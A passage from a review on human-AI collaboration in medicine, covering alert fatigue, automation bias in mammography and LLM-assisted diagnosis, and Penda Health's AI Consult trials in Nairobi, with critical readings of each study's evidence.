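Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 studies. In experiments with explanations, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people received feedback (*g* = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), but did clearly worse without it (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made little difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can find out when the AI is reliable.

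This is plausible but far from proven, as they acknowledge. The positive result rests on 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain. No experiment had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Marusich and colleagues' experiment counts somewhat against the idea, because explanations did not improve people's accuracy even though they learned the right answer after every trial. But six practice trials and 20 test trials may have been too few.

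Many operators also get poor feedback at work. Drivers seldom see a dangerous mistake, and an operator who dismisses a real alarm may not learn of it until much later. Simulator training could show people a year's worth of failures in an afternoon and give the right answer after each one.

### Letting confidence decide who does what

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing tasks so that each partner does what it does best. Only three of their experiments fixed such a division in advance, and the average gain was not significant. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this with their fact-checker, using its confidence to decide which sentences people should check. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the model's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with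 71.3% for people.

They therefore kept the model's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used people's answers for those 280. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, significantly better than the model alone, and to 91.3% when people also saw the model's quotations. The method worked because the confidence figures were accurate and because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on sentences that were hard for the model. People also did not have to resist a confident model, since they saw only the cases where they could add something. But they never saw the sentences on which the model was confident and wrong, so those errors went uncorrected.

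Practice may explain some of the last two points. The people who saw quotations worked in a later round than those who did not, and many could have taken part before. In a further round, people working alone scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and routing sentences to them gave 90.3% without any assistance. The quotations no longer helped, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than working alone. A display that works for beginners therefore needs to be tested again once they have become good at the job.

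## Do the recommendations hold for doctors using decision aids?

Most decision aids in medicine only give advice, such as a warning that a prescription conflicts with an allergy or a mark on a suspicious area of a scan. Nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts, and she usually has time to reread the notes or examine the patient again, while the driver approaching a stationary car has six seconds. But she may get warnings about any of the many patients she sees in a day, whereas the driver supervises one system on one road.

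The clinician can also learn things that the aid cannot. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in Nairobi in which an AI tool that double-checks clinicians' work helped one of them catch an infant's heart problem. The clinician heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Software that reads typed notes could suggest this examination but could not perform it.

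### Why doctors override so many alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) reports that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that the rate can still exceed 90%.

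Many of these overrides are correct. If 19 alerts in 20 are false alarms, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 95% of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, therefore set out to review both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate. But a doctor who dismisses false alarms all day may develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss alerts automatically, as computer users do with approval prompts, and so miss one that could have prevented an injury.

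One explanation is habit, and another is what the 2017 study calls cognitive overload, in which doctors receive more information than they have time to deal with. If habit is the cause, designers should concentrate on removing false alarms, such as allergy warnings about a drug that the patient is known to tolerate. If overload is the cause, designers have to reduce the total number of alerts, because even accurate ones do harm when there are too many.

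Sorting alerts by severity helps with both. The software interrupts the doctor only when a problem is serious and probably real, and shows the rest where she can look at them if she wants. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes pop-ups as the least preferred way to get doctors to accept alerts, which is another reason to use few of them. But if the software files a serious warning as minor, the doctor will probably never open it.

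### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Alert fatigue leads doctors to follow an aid too rarely. Radiologists reading mammograms can make the opposite mistake.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

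| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced group still misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. These radiologists had more than 15 years' practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions and include no unaided readings, so they don't separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, which may differ from how they respond to a product they use every day.

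A newer pilot study used a real product and did measure unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. But among healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared more with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

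Readers barely changed how they looked at the images. When the AI had missed a cancer, they fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds on average instead of 0.56. These drops of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many cancers as before. Many of them may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. However, these figures are averages over the whole case, which could hide a larger change in one spot.

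Because readers can dismiss false marks, the researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on missing fewer cancers, but without adding many marks. Reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. Designers of prescribing alerts have the opposite priority, reducing false alarms, because these wear doctors out. The cancer study was small, the reading with the tool always came second, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the study does not show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

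### Doctors who consult a language model

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a language model's fluent prose makes doctors more likely to accept its mistakes, but found no study that tested this directly. Two recent randomised trials tested whether doctors catch a model's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw some with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the training and the freedom to ignore the model did not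 fully protect them. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. Three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate the model was on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

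The score for each case was based on the average of three language models from different families, which together may catch mistakes that a single model would miss. But the researchers had planted the errors, and these may be easier for models to detect than the mistakes language models make naturally, some of which the scoring models probably share. The doctors also saw both cues together, so the trial does not show which one helped.

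Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result does count against wholesale copying, but doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and comparing all the notes does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

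### An assistant that interrupts by severity

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses severity tiers daily. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes its assistant, AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship, see most of the patients. In the first version, they had to press a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

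The version that replaced it in January 2025 works in the background:

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medication.
2. When she moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that cover Kenyan guidelines and what Penda's clinics can provide.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
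4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she can continue.
5. She decides whether to change anything. If she does, the model checks the record again.

Penda settled several of these details through testing. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed the rule on incomplete histories, which had set off too many alerts. It also chose a fast model over one that reasoned better, because late advice was of little use.

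Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the software ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

### What changed when Penda coached its staff

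During the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues whose alerts were recorded but not shown to them. Penda reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound. Starting in March, respected colleagues explained the tool at each clinic, and Penda offered individual coaching and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

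| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction once coaching began | Visits needed to avert one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11 |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 14 |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the later figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 visits in 100 to 29, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49. Coaching probably contributed to the improvement, but Penda was also fixing slow responses and adjusting the alerts during the first month, so the study cannot separate the effects. The clinicians with the most unresolved alerts got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged.

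The study also recorded how often the raters found an error behind each final colour.

| Type of decision | Left red | Left yellow | Left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours separated riskier decisions from safer ones for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Raters found an error in a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick, so a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would make the same mistake as the radiologists who passed over unmarked cancers.

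OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The raters were not told which clinicians had used the tool, which guards against some of the bias this could introduce, but two raters who saw the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They also judged written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Patients reported no significant difference in how they felt. Eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

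Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One infant in the reports died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. The visit took place early on, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

### A trial that followed the patients

A separate trial at Penda's clinics measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

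After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, at many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the alerts. That would make the tool look less useful than it is.

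NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) has a more favourable headline, based on the opinion of an expert panel. The panel rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. These ratings are encouraging but, like the earlier study's findings, they depend on written records.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was not justified in 71.6% of cases. The main problem with red alerts at Penda was therefore underreliance. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the tool. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical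 guidance but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Before or after the clinician has decided?

AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, whereas other aids give their answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements with 70 doctors, who worked through written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. The other answered first, using conventional resources, and could revise after seeing the model's diagnoses. For both groups, the model then listed where its diagnoses and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and criticised each one.

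| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the AI than with conventional resources whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own answer, and the three-point gap between the two groups was not significant. Seeing the analysis first did lead to significantly better final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. That result seems to contradict the advice to make people think before they see an answer, but the trial does not test whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice, because the model was better at these cases than the doctors were and the researchers planted no errors. In the group that answered first, 8% of cases got worse on diagnosis and next steps after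 the doctor consulted the AI, which shows that even a generally helpful model can mislead.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the model. Its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it received the doctor's answers along with the case, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion that merely repeats the first gives the doctor false reassurance. Designers can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's view, and showing its analysis only after she has answered. AI Consult might have the same weakness, since it reads the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it.

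In Penda's experience, advice also has to arrive after the clinician forms a view and before she shares it with the patient.

### Does using an aid erode skill?

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known recent evidence from medicine is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

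If the AI caused that fall, doctors had within months become worse at finding growths by themselves. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so changes in workload, staffing or the mix of patients could also explain the result. Once doctors could choose to use AI, they may also have examined different kinds of patients without it. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skills but searched less carefully when it was off, in which case a reminder might be enough to restore their performance. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then have all of them work without it.

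Penda's study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the software's first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. That is encouraging, but these clinicians still had the tool, and nobody tested them after taking it away. They also knew that Penda was tracking their red alerts, and may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger them.

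The two results may differ because the aids are designed differently. The colonoscopy aid points out growths while the doctor is still searching, so it does some of the searching for her. AI Consult gives criticism only after the clinician has done the work. This fits Endsley and Kiris's view that people lose awareness when they only receive decisions, but no study has compared the two designs on the same task.

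### What carries over to the clinic

The recommendations on common ground apply with little change. A clinician needs to know whether the aid has finished checking and what it has checked. Penda's green tick shows that the check is finished, but it would be more accurate with the label "no serious problem found in these notes". The aid uses only what the clinician has recorded, so Penda had to persuade some clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

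The advice on coordination needs more adjustment. Much of the advice for cars and cockpits is about when a machine may act without approval, which an aid that only advises never does. Attention is scarce in a clinic, so designers have to decide which problems justify interrupting the clinician. Using the least forceful alert that works is still good advice, and Penda's three colours are a reasonable way to follow it. Cameras that check where a driver is looking have no obvious equivalent for doctors, because the radiologists looked at the images almost as much as before and still missed the cancers.

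Calibrated trust matters as much in medicine as in driving, but general warnings against overreliance would be a mistake. They might help a radiologist who trusts a scan that the aid left unmarked, but would probably harm patients at Penda, where clinicians already disregarded too much good advice. Hospitals need to measure how often their own staff reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice. To detect the first error, they can run an aid without showing its output to clinicians at first, as Penda did, and later review the alerts that clinicians leave unresolved. To detect the second, they would have to include some known errors in training cases, as Olson and Sarter did with pilots.
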